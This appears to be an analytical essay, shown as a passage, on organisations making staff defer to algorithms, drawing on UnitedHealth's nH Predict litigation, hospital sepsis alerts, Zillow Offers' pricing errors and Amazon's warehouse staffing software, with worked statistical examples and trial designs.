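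Until November 2023, the staff who handled requests for admission could not approve most requests from people who lived permanently in nursing homes and had to send them to a doctor. One employee said the doctors almost always refused. naviHealth disputed this but also said it did not know its denial rates, so it could not have known whether the doctors' review was a formality.

### The Lokken lawsuit

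Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealthcare in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed those about the insurance contract to continue. UnitedHealthcare's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the remaining dispute is about whether they did or the company let software decide.

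UnitedHealth argued that targets for care coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but the magistrate judge disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care. It must also produce what its internal AI Review Board wrote about nH Predict. It can withhold the tool's source code and the data behind it, so the plaintiffs will learn more about the pressure on staff than about the accuracy of the forecasts.

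Personnel records may contain little evidence of the pressure on staff. A personnel director at UnitedHealth said under oath that managers' notes are not part of personnel records, which generally leave out informal reprimands. The code for a dismissal might be only "voluntary" or "involuntary". There may be no record of a supervisor asking a case manager whether she needed retraining.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. The company started using both at the same time, so it is not possible to tell from the increase which one caused it.

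The case is still a long way from a verdict. The plaintiffs want damages for overpaying for insurance that did not include the human review they were promised. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that this request came more than a year too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

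### Where the 90% error rate comes from

News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the Lokken complaint. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that it is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose the company denies further care to 100,000 patients. If 0.2% appeal and 90% of them win, 200 appeal and 180 win. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so from the appeals alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case 90% would overstate the error rate across all denials. But many people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know how,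 so the small number of appeals does not show that the other denials were sound.

The same patient can also win more than one appeal, so a few patients could account for many of the reversals. A former case manager told STAT that after a successful appeal, her supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately, and that another denial nearly always followed. naviHealth said it might deny the same patient again because an obstacle to going home no longer applied, or because it disagreed with the outside reviewer.

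An appeal decides whether a patient met Medicare's rules when the payments stopped, so the 90% figure also doesn't measure how accurate nH Predict's forecasts are. A forecast that is right on average can still be too short for half the patients, and it does harm if staff treat it as a deadline for all of them.

Reversals are common elsewhere in the industry too. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals and won over 80% of those appeals, so roughly a tenth of all the refusals ended in a reversal. This figure is much more reliable than any estimate based on the 0.2%, but it covers many insurers and kinds of care and cannot be attributed to one program.

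To find the real error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody challenged. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample of class members and received no answer. It made the offer in an argument about identifying employees, but the records could also help to establish the error rate.

### Nurses who have to act on an alert

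Many US hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes an alert a few years earlier for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, so much fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

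The software had only raised an alert. A protocol turned the alert into an order for fluids, and the charge nurse enforced the protocol. Hart had no approved way to override it and had to disobey a colleague. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. She thought so because it took no account of her patient's leukaemia, but she believed she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to some risk of infection, and the test was negative.

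UC Davis says Beebe did not have to follow the protocol. It describes the protocol as a recommendation, says nurses should use their judgment and contact the doctor, and says it disciplines nobody for an override unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care". Perhaps Beebe misunderstood the policy, or perhaps her managers applied it more strictly than the hospital describes. Either way, she acted as though she had no choice. One negative test is also poor evidence against the alert, since even useful alerts for a deadly condition will often be false alarms.

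Hospitals have good reason to want staff to respond quickly to a sepsis alert, because early treatment matters and arguing about the alert delays it. The software can also track more data than a nurse can. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes an emergency-department tool that monitors over 150 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and medication. Its designers chose to alert nurses rather than doctors. A fixed protocol also protects patients whose nurse is inexperienced or has too many patients.

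These reasons support requiring nurses to check every alert more strongly than they support requiring nurses to treat every alert. A needless check wastes a few minutes, but a large dose of fluid could have killed Hart's patient. At Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurce there, estimates that about half are false. That may be acceptable if checks are quick, although Mitchell says they take nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams.

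The argument for making staff follow an algorithm also depends on how well the software performs. Many hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that the model's second version performs better.

In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, reported by Becker's, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it. That last group is about 78 nurses, or 7% of all respondents. The union has an interest in the answer, and nurses who had had trouble with AI may have been more likely to respond.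 The survey covered prompts about staffing as well as patient care, and Beebe's dispute with her hospital shows that a nurse's understanding of the rules can differ from her employer's. The survey is reasonable evidence that some nurses feel bound to follow software they doubt, but it does not reliably show how many.

The newer evidence is mostly testimony. The nurses Scientific American interviewed said they welcomed carefully tested tools. Rossetti (2026) quotes a nurse from a national study who wants AI to have "some built-in component for clinical judgment".

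UC Davis also ran a trial that supported nurses' doubts. In 2023 it tested the BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe found the alerts vague, and says that nurses who asked questions beforehand came across as resistant to technology. The hospital kept its existing monitors running during the roughly year-long trial, then dropped the device because its alerts had no clear advantage. Beebe says nurses spotted the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. Because nurses could keep working as usual, the hospital could compare the device with their normal practice.

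Rules can also change how nurses think. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Other clinicians warned that nurses who are penalised for overriding it will rely on it more. A nurse who at first complies under protest may eventually stop looking for reasons to object. Her behaviour then looks like automation bias, but her employer helped to cause it.

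### When overriding is allowed but costly

UC Davis says its nurses may use their judgment, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators may approve more care. Neither uses a locked field to stop staff from overriding the algorithm. Whether staff can really use this freedom depends on the consequences they face for doing so.

Challenging the algorithm's predicted date takes much more time than accepting it, because staff who argue for a longer stay have to gather evidence that the patient still needs care. The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that reduces the time per patient from 89 minutes to 60, including calls, meetings and paperwork. The case manager told STAT that it was impossible to do everything properly.

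To show that an employer is enforcing deference, one would need evidence that staff accept outputs they disagree with because the employer pressures them to. A heavy workload is not enforced deference by itself, since a hospital that cannot recruit enough nurses may sincerely want them to question alerts. A low override rate does not prove enforced deference either.

Researchers could test this disagreement fairly easily by asking case managers, in confidence, how long each patient needs, once before they see the forecast and again after they file their recommendation. Suppose a case manager first says 24 days, then files 17. If her second confidential answer is 17, she has changed her mind, which may be automation bias or a sensible response to new information. If it is still 24, she has filed a recommendation against her own judgment.

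It is harder to find out why staff follow the algorithm, but the naviHealth target offers a way. A case manager uses up her allowance of extra days as her patients overstay. If she requests fewer extensions for equally ill patients when the allowance is nearly gone, the target is affecting her decisions, because automation bias should not vary with the number of days she has left. Researchers could also compare similar patients before and after the limit fell from 3% to 1%. Comparing busy and quiet weeks would be less informative, because tired people check less carefully even when nobody is pressuring them.

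The most direct evidence would be what happened to staff who overrode the software and were right. If naviHealth warned or dismissed case managers for extensions that an independent reviewer would have approved, it was making them defer to the software, whatever its written policy was. If supervisors considered why a target was missed and excused justified misses, as the company says, case managers had more freedom than the former employees describe. The records that UnitedHealth must now produce might show which of these happened, if supervisors wrote down their reasons.

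## What a firm loses when staff stop objecting

When an analyst approves the software's price of $400,000 for a house he thinks is worth $380,000, the company avoids an argument and perhaps a delay, but it loses a second estimate of the price. How useful that estimate is depends on how accurate the analyst is and whether he and the software tend to make the same mistakes.

### A less accurate checker still helps

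Suppose a company's model for valuing houses has a typical error of 4% and its analyst has a typical error of 5%. The typical error is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of errors are smaller than it. Neither the model nor the analyst values houses too high or too low on average. Their errors are independent, so the analyst is no more likely to overvalue a house when the model does. If the company let the analyst replace every model price with their own, its typical error would rise from 4% to 5%.

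It can do better by averaging the two prices, with a weight of *w* on the model and 1 − *w* on the analyst. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

w²σₘ² + (1 − w)²σₐ²

where σₘ is the model's typical error and σₐ is the analyst's. To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set the derivative with respect to *w* to zero:

2wσₘ² − 2(1 − w)σₐ² = 0

Solving for *w* gives

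w = σₐ² / (σₘ² + σₐ²)

If the model's typical error is 4% and the analyst's is 5%, the best weight on the model is 0.0025/0.0041, or about 0.61. The combined error is then about 3.1%, lower than either alone. On a $400,000 house, the typical error falls from $16,000 with the model alone to about $12,500. The analyst helps despite being less accurate because some of his errors cancel the model's.

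The company doesn't need to know the exact weight, because a plain average of the two prices is almost as good, with a typical error of 3.2%.

The formula prices the house next to the derelict one at about $392,000, compared with the analyst's $380,000. This may put too little weight on the analyst's estimate, since he has seen something that is missing from the model's data. If the model's typical error is 8% for houses with derelict neighbours, the best weight on the model falls to 0.28 and the combined price to about $386,000. A good analyst would therefore change some prices a lot and leave most alone. Only field studies can show whether real staff change the right prices.

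The analyst needs to report what he really thinks, but he does not need the power to override the model, because the company can do the averaging itself.

### How quickly disagreement reveals a fault

A company has to wait for a house to sell before it can measure the model's error, but it can measure the gap between the model's price and the analyst's on the same day. Subtracting one price from the other cancels out the true value and leaves the difference between the two errors. In the example, this gap has a standard deviation of √(0.0016 + 0.0025), or 6.4%.

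The gap between an analyst's price and the model's on a single house is weak evidence of a problem, because the two will differ by 5% or more on about 43% of houses even when nothing is wrong. The average gap over 100 houses varies much less, with a standard error of 6.4%/√100, or 0.64%. Suppose house prices fall by 5%, and the analysts' prices reflect the fall but the model's do not. The average gap then moves from around zero to around 5%, a shift of nearly eight standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

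Zillow bought 9,680 homes in its peak quarter, so 100 homes is about one day's buying at that pace. Resales take much longer to reveal the problem, because iBuyers held a house for a median of roughly 100 days, according to Buchak and colleagues. In that time, a company buying at Zillow's pace would acquire another 10,500 homes. If each was worth $400,000 and cost 5% too much, the company would overpay by $210 million. Some houses would sell sooner, but overpriced houses tend to sell last, so the early sales would make the prices look better than they were.

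A fault in one city would take longer to find. Zillow bought in about two dozen markets, so at its peak it averaged about 30 homes per market per week. The standard error for 30 homes is 1.2%, so a 5% shift would still be more than four standard errors. Analysts also price houses that the company never buys, which would help them find the fault sooner.

However, the gap between the analysts' prices and the model's shows only that something has changed. The market may have fallen without the model's prices reflecting it, or the analysts may have read some gloomy headlines and marked everything down. A software update could also have changed the model's prices. To find out which explanation is right, the company could check whether nearby sellers are cutting their asking prices, or pay for outside appraisals of a few dozen of the disputed houses.

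Managers learn even less from a gap they created on purpose. If they add 7% to every offer, they should expect the analysts' prices to be about 7% below the offers. The useful comparison is between the analysts' prices and the model's figures before the addition. If that gap starts to widen in August, the managers have a reason to ask whether the addition they chose in May still makes sense.

If a limit on overrides leads analysts to change only the ten prices in 100 that they doubt most, this evidence weakens but does not disappear. After a 5% shift, the average gap in the company's records would be only about 1.6%. That would still be unusual, at nearly four standard errors, but would look like a much smaller problem. If the analysts approve everything, the recorded gap is zero whatever happens to the market.

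### Why sellers accept the wrong offers

Homeowners can refuse low offers, so a company's pricing errors don't cancel out across its purchases. Suppose three homes are each worth $400,000, and a company offers $380,000 for one, $400,000 for another and $420,000 for the last. The offers are right on average, but if owners refuse anything below the true value, the company buys only the last two and overpays by an average of $10,000 per home.

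Now add 7% to every offer:

| Original offer | Accepted? | Overpayment | Offer plus 7% | Accepted? | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | No | – | $406,600 | Yes | $6,600 |
| $400,000 | Yes | $0 | $428,000 | Yes | $28,000 |
| $420,000 | Yes | $20,000 | $449,400 | Yes | $49,400 |

The company now buys all three homes and overpays by $28,000 on average. Its total overpayment rises from $20,000 to $84,000, so the extra home has cost it $64,000 in overpayments. Of that, $6,600 is the overpayment on the extra home itself, and the other $57,400 went to two owners who would have sold to the company anyway. If the model's figures had started about 7% too low, the same addition would have corrected them, and the average overpayment would have been back near $10,000.

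Real owners often accept a discount for a quick sale. Suppose these owners would take 5% less, or $380,000, and the company offers 5% less than each of its estimates. It offers $361,000, $380,000 and $399,000, and buys the last two. It expected to pay $20,000 less than each home was worth, but adverse selection cuts the average saving by nearly half, to $10,500.

Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a quick valuation produces an average price for good homes ("peaches") and flawed ones ("lemons") that look alike in the data. The owner of a good home wonders why the offer is so low, while the owner of a flawed one is delighted. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, says iBuyers rely on sellers' own reports about their homes because a fast sale leaves no time for a thorough inspection.

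A company can also overpay when the seller knows nothing the company doesn't. If several companies bid for a house, the highest bid often comes from the one that overestimated the house's value the most. This is called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. An owner with offers from Zillow, Opendoor and a local investor would tend to pick whichever buyer had overvalued the house the most.

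More accurate prices reduce both kinds of loss. If errors follow a bell curve and owners accept only offers at or above the true value, the average overpayment is about 0.8 times the typical error. On a $400,000 house, that is about $12,800 with the model's 4% error and $10,000 with the combined error of 3.1%. The analyst's opinion is worth about $2,800 per purchase. If only one offer in ten leads to a purchase, it is worth $280 per offer, which would pay for a few hours of most analysts' time.

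The iBuyer data fit this account. Buchak and colleagues used sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to work out which kinds of house were hard to price from recorded characteristics. They then looked at what iBuyers bought in five markets between 2013 and 2018. The companies avoided the hardest quarter of houses altogether. When they bought other harder-to-price houses, they earned lower annual returns than ordinary owners did on similarly difficult ones, and took longer to resell them. The shortfall in returns remained after the researchers allowed for how quickly each house was likely to sell, an adjustment they needed because a slow sale lowers the annual return even if the purchase price was fair.

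Buchak's co-author Tomasz Piskorski writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract sellers with problem properties. This figure comes from a market simulation, not observed sales. The researchers also simulated a very fast market, where an ordinary listing takes about 30 days to sell. In that market, owners of good homes mostly stop selling to iBuyers, and around 80% of the homes that the iBuyer's check passes as sound turn out to need repairs.

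In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that an iBuyer should have expected losses if it kept expanding, but they decline to guess why Zillow did so. Other iBuyers appear to have cut their purchases late that year. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, also names adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure.

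Hidden flaws probably explain only a small part of Zillow's losses. In the simulation, the flaws that iBuyers miss cost an estimated $1,490 per affected house. Even if every home Zillow bought had such a flaw, the cost would be far below the 5% to 7% the company expected to lose. The estimate comes from calmer years and the true cost may have been higher in 2021, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the losses.

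The same simulation gives a reason to limit human checking. If a company took ten days longer to close each purchase so that it could value homes more accurately, its market share would fall from about 5% to below 1%, because its customers want speed. A fast company with much poorer valuations would keep just under 2%. It is therefore practical for an iBuyer to have an analyst spend an hour on the photographs, but not to delay the sale by ten days.

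### When objections are worth less

The combined error of 3.1% depends on the analyst judging the price independently, but Zillow's pricing experts usually started from the Zestimate. Suppose an analyst sees the model's price before giving his own, and reports a figure halfway between that price and the one he would otherwise have given. If the company still gives the model a weight of 0.61, the combined error rises to about 3.4%. A 5% shift in the market then appears as a gap of 2.5% between the analyst's figure and the model's. The company could still detect the shift, because the ordinary gaps also shrink by half, but it would underestimate the fault unless it knew how much the model's price had influenced its analysts.

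Homeowners rely heavily on such figures. Fu and colleagues used changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to separate the Zestimate's effect from other influences on price. They found that a 1% higher Zestimate led owners to ask for 0.733% more. An analyst who values houses for a living may be harder to sway than an owner who rarely sells one, but the figure probably still has some effect.

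Analysts and models can also share blind spots. If both rely on the same recent sales, both will be too high when those sales were too high. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error gains another term:

2w(1 − w)ρσₘσₐ

With a correlation of 0.5, the best combination has an error of 3.8%, barely better than the model's 4%. A less accurate analyst stops helping once the correlation reaches σₘ/σₐ, which is 4/5, or 0.8, in this example. At that point the best weight on his estimate is zero. To keep the correlation down, a company would want its analysts to concentrate on information the model lacks, such as the state of the house next door, instead of repeating the model's calculations with less data.

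The analysts' valuations won't differ from the model's if neither reflects a change in the market, or if both are right about what a house is worth today but the company's forecast of the resale price is wrong. Analysts at Zillow who were asked only for current values could have agreed with the model every day without exposing the company's mistaken forecast.

Too many false alarms would also make the gap less useful. Suppose a company checks the average gap once a week in each of 25 cities and investigates whenever it exceeds two standard errors. Chance alone will produce about one false alarm a week, and managers may soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts false alarms to about one every 15 weeks. With 30 homes a week in each city, the company would still catch a real 5% shift in the first week about 90% of the time.

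These figures also assume that the analysts' errors are independent. If the analysts all read the same newspaper, the mood they share will not average out, however many houses they price. If that mood typically moves their prices up or down by 1%, the standard error over 100 homes rises from 0.64% to about 1.2%. A 5% shift would still be obvious, but a 2% shift would not.

Analysts may also have personal reasons to object. An analyst who has to explain every unsold house will prefer low prices, and one who earns a bonus for purchases will prefer high ones. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) describes the same problem among estate agents, who may undervalue a home to sell it with less effort or overvalue it to win the client from a rival.

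A constant bias in analysts' prices is easy to correct. If analysts have always priced 3% below the model, a company can treat a 3% gap as normal and look for changes. A bias that shifts when the bonus scheme changes is harder to deal with, because the shift can look just like a change in the market.

Averaging also gives analysts a reason to exaggerate. If the company gives the analyst's price a weight of only 0.39, he would have to enter about $349,000 to bring the final figure down to the $380,000 he believes in. The company could discourage this by comparing each analyst's prices with later resale prices, so that exaggerating worsens his record.

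### How a company's own prices can hide an error

A company that buys many houses changes the data it uses to value the next ones. Suppose a company pays $428,000 for houses worth $400,000, and its purchases make up half of the recent sales in a neighbourhood. The average recorded price is then $414,000. If the valuation model treats these purchases like any other sales, it will value similar houses at about $414,000, and the overpayment will look like $14,000 instead of $28,000. The company can avoid this by leaving its own purchases out of the data.

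The effect would usually be much smaller across a whole city. Together, iBuyers accounted for about 6% of sales in Phoenix in 2018. If they had overpaid by 7% for each home, the average price would have risen by only 0.4%.

Published estimates can hide errors even when the company buys nothing. Malik and Manzoor modelled a market in which buyers and sellers give some weight, α, to an algorithm's estimate. Apart from random noise, the sale price is then

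(1 − α) × true value + α × estimate

The company cannot observe the true value, so it measures its accuracy by comparing the estimate with the sale price. But the estimate moves the sale price closer to it, so the measured error is only 1 − α times the real one. From Zillow data, Malik and Manzoor estimated that raising a Zestimate by $10,000 raised the expected sale price by $1,500, which makes α about 0.15. A real error of $40,000 would then look like $34,000. If people relied on the estimate completely, the measured error would be zero however wrong the estimate was.

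Their model also has a self-reinforcing step. As the measured error shrinks, the algorithm reports more confidence, so people rely on it more and the measured error shrinks further. In the extreme case, the estimates match sale prices perfectly, but neither is connected to what buyers would otherwise have paid. The published estimate also reduces disagreement between buyers and sellers, which could have been a sign that the estimate might be wrong.

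Zillow's figures hint at overconfidence. When the company updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the range displayed around each estimate became wider, possibly because the earlier ranges had been too narrow. Malik and Manzoor say this makes overconfidence plausible but does not confirm their model.

*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) describes a different source of error. A house goes to the highest bidder, so a model trained on sale prices learns what the keenest buyer paid, which is more than most buyers thought the house was worth. The paper concludes that such a model overestimates a house's fair value. It notes that Zillow's losses are consistent with this, but also with several other explanations. The argument is weaker for an iBuyer than for someone buying a home to live in, because the iBuyer also sells to the highest bidder.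 The overestimate matters more if the market cools before the resale, because the highest of ten bids in spring is likely to beat the highest of two in autumn, even if each bidder's opinion of the house stays the same.

The best evidence against lasting errors comes from Fu and colleagues, who followed the cycle from estimate to asking price to sale price and back to estimate. Owners' asking prices respond strongly to the Zestimate, but once the asking price is set, a 1% higher Zestimate raises the sale price by only 0.081%. Each effect they measured is less than one-for-one, so an error shrinks as it passes through the cycle. Averaging over many comparable homes reduces it further. When they simulated a market in which all Zestimates suddenly became too high, by 20% on average, asking and sale prices jumped, fell back quickly, and returned to normal after about 60 weeks.

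They also compared postcodes where the start of the Covid-19 pandemic had temporarily pushed sale prices up with postcodes where it had pushed them down. The difference disappeared within a few months. Malik and Manzoor also expect mistakes about individual homes to fade, so this contradicts them less than it seems to. They are concerned that the algorithm's reported accuracy will become misleading.

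Even if a pricing error fades within a few months, which is a short time for a housing market, an iBuyer may buy thousands of homes while its sales data still partly support the wrong price. An analyst who starts from the company's estimate will tend to repeat the error, but one who values the house from other evidence could reveal it on the day of the offer.

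## The argument that an algorithm can be tested only if staff comply

Amazon's planners wrote in an internal document that the company could not truly measure an algorithm's accuracy without making warehouse managers follow it. This is almost the opposite of the view that organisations have a reason to let staff disagree with software because disagreement can reveal a fault in it. Business Insider reported the planners' claim in July 2026, after obtaining planning documents and Slack messages. The fullest summary of its report is *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

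### Amazon's staffing software

The main tool is Full Facility Load Balancing, which Amazon is testing in warehouses that use robots. It forecasts package volumes, recalculates each area's staffing needs about every three minutes, and recommends moving workers between jobs, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). If packers have little to do and sorting is falling behind, it might recommend moving five packers to sorting. A related tool, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans, and another, Right Link Station, automatically records when workers in support roles check in.

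Amazon's documents give modelled savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, or about $28 for each hour saved. Amazon calls these figures hypothetical. Any saving depends on managers acting on the recommendations, which many did not do.

Some managers complained that the software recommended fewer staff in response to a brief dip in package volume. Others said it moved people away from urgent work, stopped managers from reassigning idle workers, or left workers unable to accept new tasks while different systems synchronised. One blamed the automatic moves for packages circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a manager who asked whether the software understood that a man of 6 foot 3 was "way better at chasing" than a 67-year-old woman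 under 5 feet tall. A manager could plausibly know such details about their workers. BloombergQuint described an Amazon warehouse with 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, or about 32 workers per manager.

Amazon's documents also describe how managers got round the software. At some sites, they put more people in an area than it recommended, hid hours by editing time records, or exploited loopholes. Other managers openly asked for the controls to be removed. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for someone to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

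Amazon concluded that advice alone would not change what managers did. It planned to track their overrides more closely and limit how far they could depart from the recommendations. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," one document read. Amazon's measures of success for the year included fewer manual changes to staffing.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software gave them better information. According to Amazon, the quotations came from an early planning document, and the problems were not widespread or persistent. It added that the Slack channel had only a few managers and existed to collect criticism of the pilot.

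The exchange about turning off enforcement partly supports both accounts. Enforcement was running in at least one test, so managers did not always have the final say. But one manager got it suspended in minutes, which the pricing analyst at Zillow Offers never managed to do. The pilot was a mild case of enforced deference, and the plan for 2026 would go much further. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still describes the stricter controls as a plan, and there seem to be no later reports of whether Amazon introduced them.

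The managers weren't necessarily right about staffing. Some wanted to keep extra people to protect their own area's productivity, which can hurt the rest of the warehouse. If the packing manager keeps five people packing doesn't need, sorting runs short of staff. Nobody has published figures showing whether shifts went better when managers followed the software.

### What the argument gets right

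Amazon's reasoning probably runs roughly as follows:

- When a manager overrides a recommendation, different things happen in the warehouse.
- The result of the manager's plan does not show what the software's plan would have produced.
- Amazon can therefore judge the software's plans only if managers follow them.

Suppose the software recommends moving five of twenty packers to sorting at 10 o'clock. The manager refuses, and packing finishes on time. Nobody can tell from that morning's results whether the manager prevented a backlog or whether fifteen packers would also have finished on time.

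Looking at more mornings doesn't solve the problem, because managers choose when to override. Suppose an area handles 100 packages per labour hour on a normal day and 90 on a hectic one. Managers override only on hectic days, and doing so raises the figure by 3. Shifts with overrides then average 93 and shifts without them average 100, so overrides appear to lower productivity even though they raise it.

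Amazon's software also balances staffing across a whole building, so one manager's refusal affects the others. The head of sorting may follow every recommendation and still fall behind because the head of packing kept five people the software had recommended moving to sorting. Three minutes later the software recalculates from where the workers actually are, so nobody sees how the original plan would have worked.

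Secret evasion is worse, because it corrupts the data. If twenty people work in packing but the edited records show fifteen, output per hour appears a third higher than it was. Software that relies on those records may then recommend too few packers.

Amazon is right, then, that it cannot learn the effect of a staffing plan from shifts in which managers replaced it. But it can check its volume forecasts whether or not managers comply, because the number of packages arriving at a warehouse does not depend on where a manager puts five packers. House valuations can also be checked without compliance. If an analyst lowers an offer and the owner sells to someone else, the company can still compare the sale price with the software's valuation.

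Enforcement can make a forecast harder to test. If naviHealth's case managers end patients' care on the date the software predicted, the predictions will look accurate whatever the patients needed. If Amazon measured accuracy by the gap between recommended and actual staffing, it could close the gap immediately by enforcing the recommendations, without improving the software.

### What universal compliance hides

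If every manager complies, Amazon learns what the software's plans achieve but can no longer see what managers would have achieved if they were free to override them. Suppose its warehouses handle 102 packages per labour hour under enforcement. Enforcement has raised productivity if managers free to override the plans would have reached 100, but lowered it if they would have reached 105.

Amazon could compare the 102 with the previous year's figure, but it may also have installed new robots, hired less experienced workers or had a busier season. The number of manual changes doesn't help either, because enforcement will reduce it whether the warehouses do better or worse.

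Amazon has to choose between requiring managers to follow the software and letting them overrule it. To compare the two policies fairly, it needs shifts under each that are otherwise alike.

### A randomised trial

An organisation can create comparable groups by choosing at random on which shifts managers must follow the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose it picks 400 shifts out of 800 this way. On the other 400, managers also see the recommendations but may override them. Because the choice is random, both groups should have a similar mix of hectic days, new workers and broken machines.

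Amazon also classes each shift as steady or volatile, according to how unevenly packages arrived. These are invented results, in packages per labour hour:

| Type of shift | Managers must follow | Managers may override | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (300 in each group) | 105 | 101 | +4 |
| Volatile (100 in each group) | 93 | 97 | −4 |
| All shifts | 102 | 100 | +2 |

If results for shifts of the same type vary with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error of the overall difference is

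8 × √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.57

The 95% interval for the effect of enforcement is then about 0.9 to 3.1. Amazon would be right that overrides reduced output on average. But on volatile shifts the managers did better by 4 packages an hour, about 3.5 times the standard error for those shifts.

The best policy would be to enforce the recommendations on steady shifts and allow overrides on volatile ones. That would give 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 97 = 103, which is higher than either simpler rule gives. It would work only if managers could recognise a volatile shift early enough. If every manager had complied, Amazon would have seen volatile shifts reach only 93 and might have blamed the volatility, because it would not have seen the 97 that overrides produce.

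A small trial could easily miss all this. With 100 shifts in each group instead of 400, the interval for the overall effect would run from −0.2 to 4.2, so Amazon could not rule out that enforcement had no effect.

Amazon could also randomise whole warehouses. This avoids one shift leaving a backlog that makes the next shift look bad, but it makes the comparison much less precise. If each group has five warehouses, and warehouses' averages vary with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is at least 3.8, however many shifts each warehouse works. That is too large to detect an effect of 2. A reasonable compromise is to switch each warehouse between the two rules, a week at a time and in random order, and compare its results under each rule.

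A trial of this kind doesn't need perfect compliance. Suppose managers actually follow the software in 90% of the shifts where they must, and in 50% of the shifts where they have a choice. The rule has changed what they do in 40% of shifts, and those shifts have to account for the whole average gain of 2. The gain in each is

2 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 5

This calculation assumes that enforcement affects output only by changing whether managers comply, and that it makes nobody less willing to comply. If workers slow down because they resent the new rule, the calculation will be wrong. But even though a tenth of the managers under enforcement evaded it, the calculation estimates the effect in exactly the shifts that Amazon and its managers disagree about.

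### Silent running and override logs

Before a company requires staff to follow the software, it can have the software store its recommendations without showing them to anyone on the floor. Managers assign staff as usual, and engineers can then compare the software's forecasts with the packages that arrived.

They can also investigate the complaint about brief dips by counting how often the software recommended moving workers out of an area and withdrew the recommendation within fifteen minutes. If it did so in 30 of 100 dips, they could fix the fault before anyone walked across the building unnecessarily. But silent running cannot show how much the warehouse would have handled if the workers had moved, so some managers have to follow the recommendations to find out.

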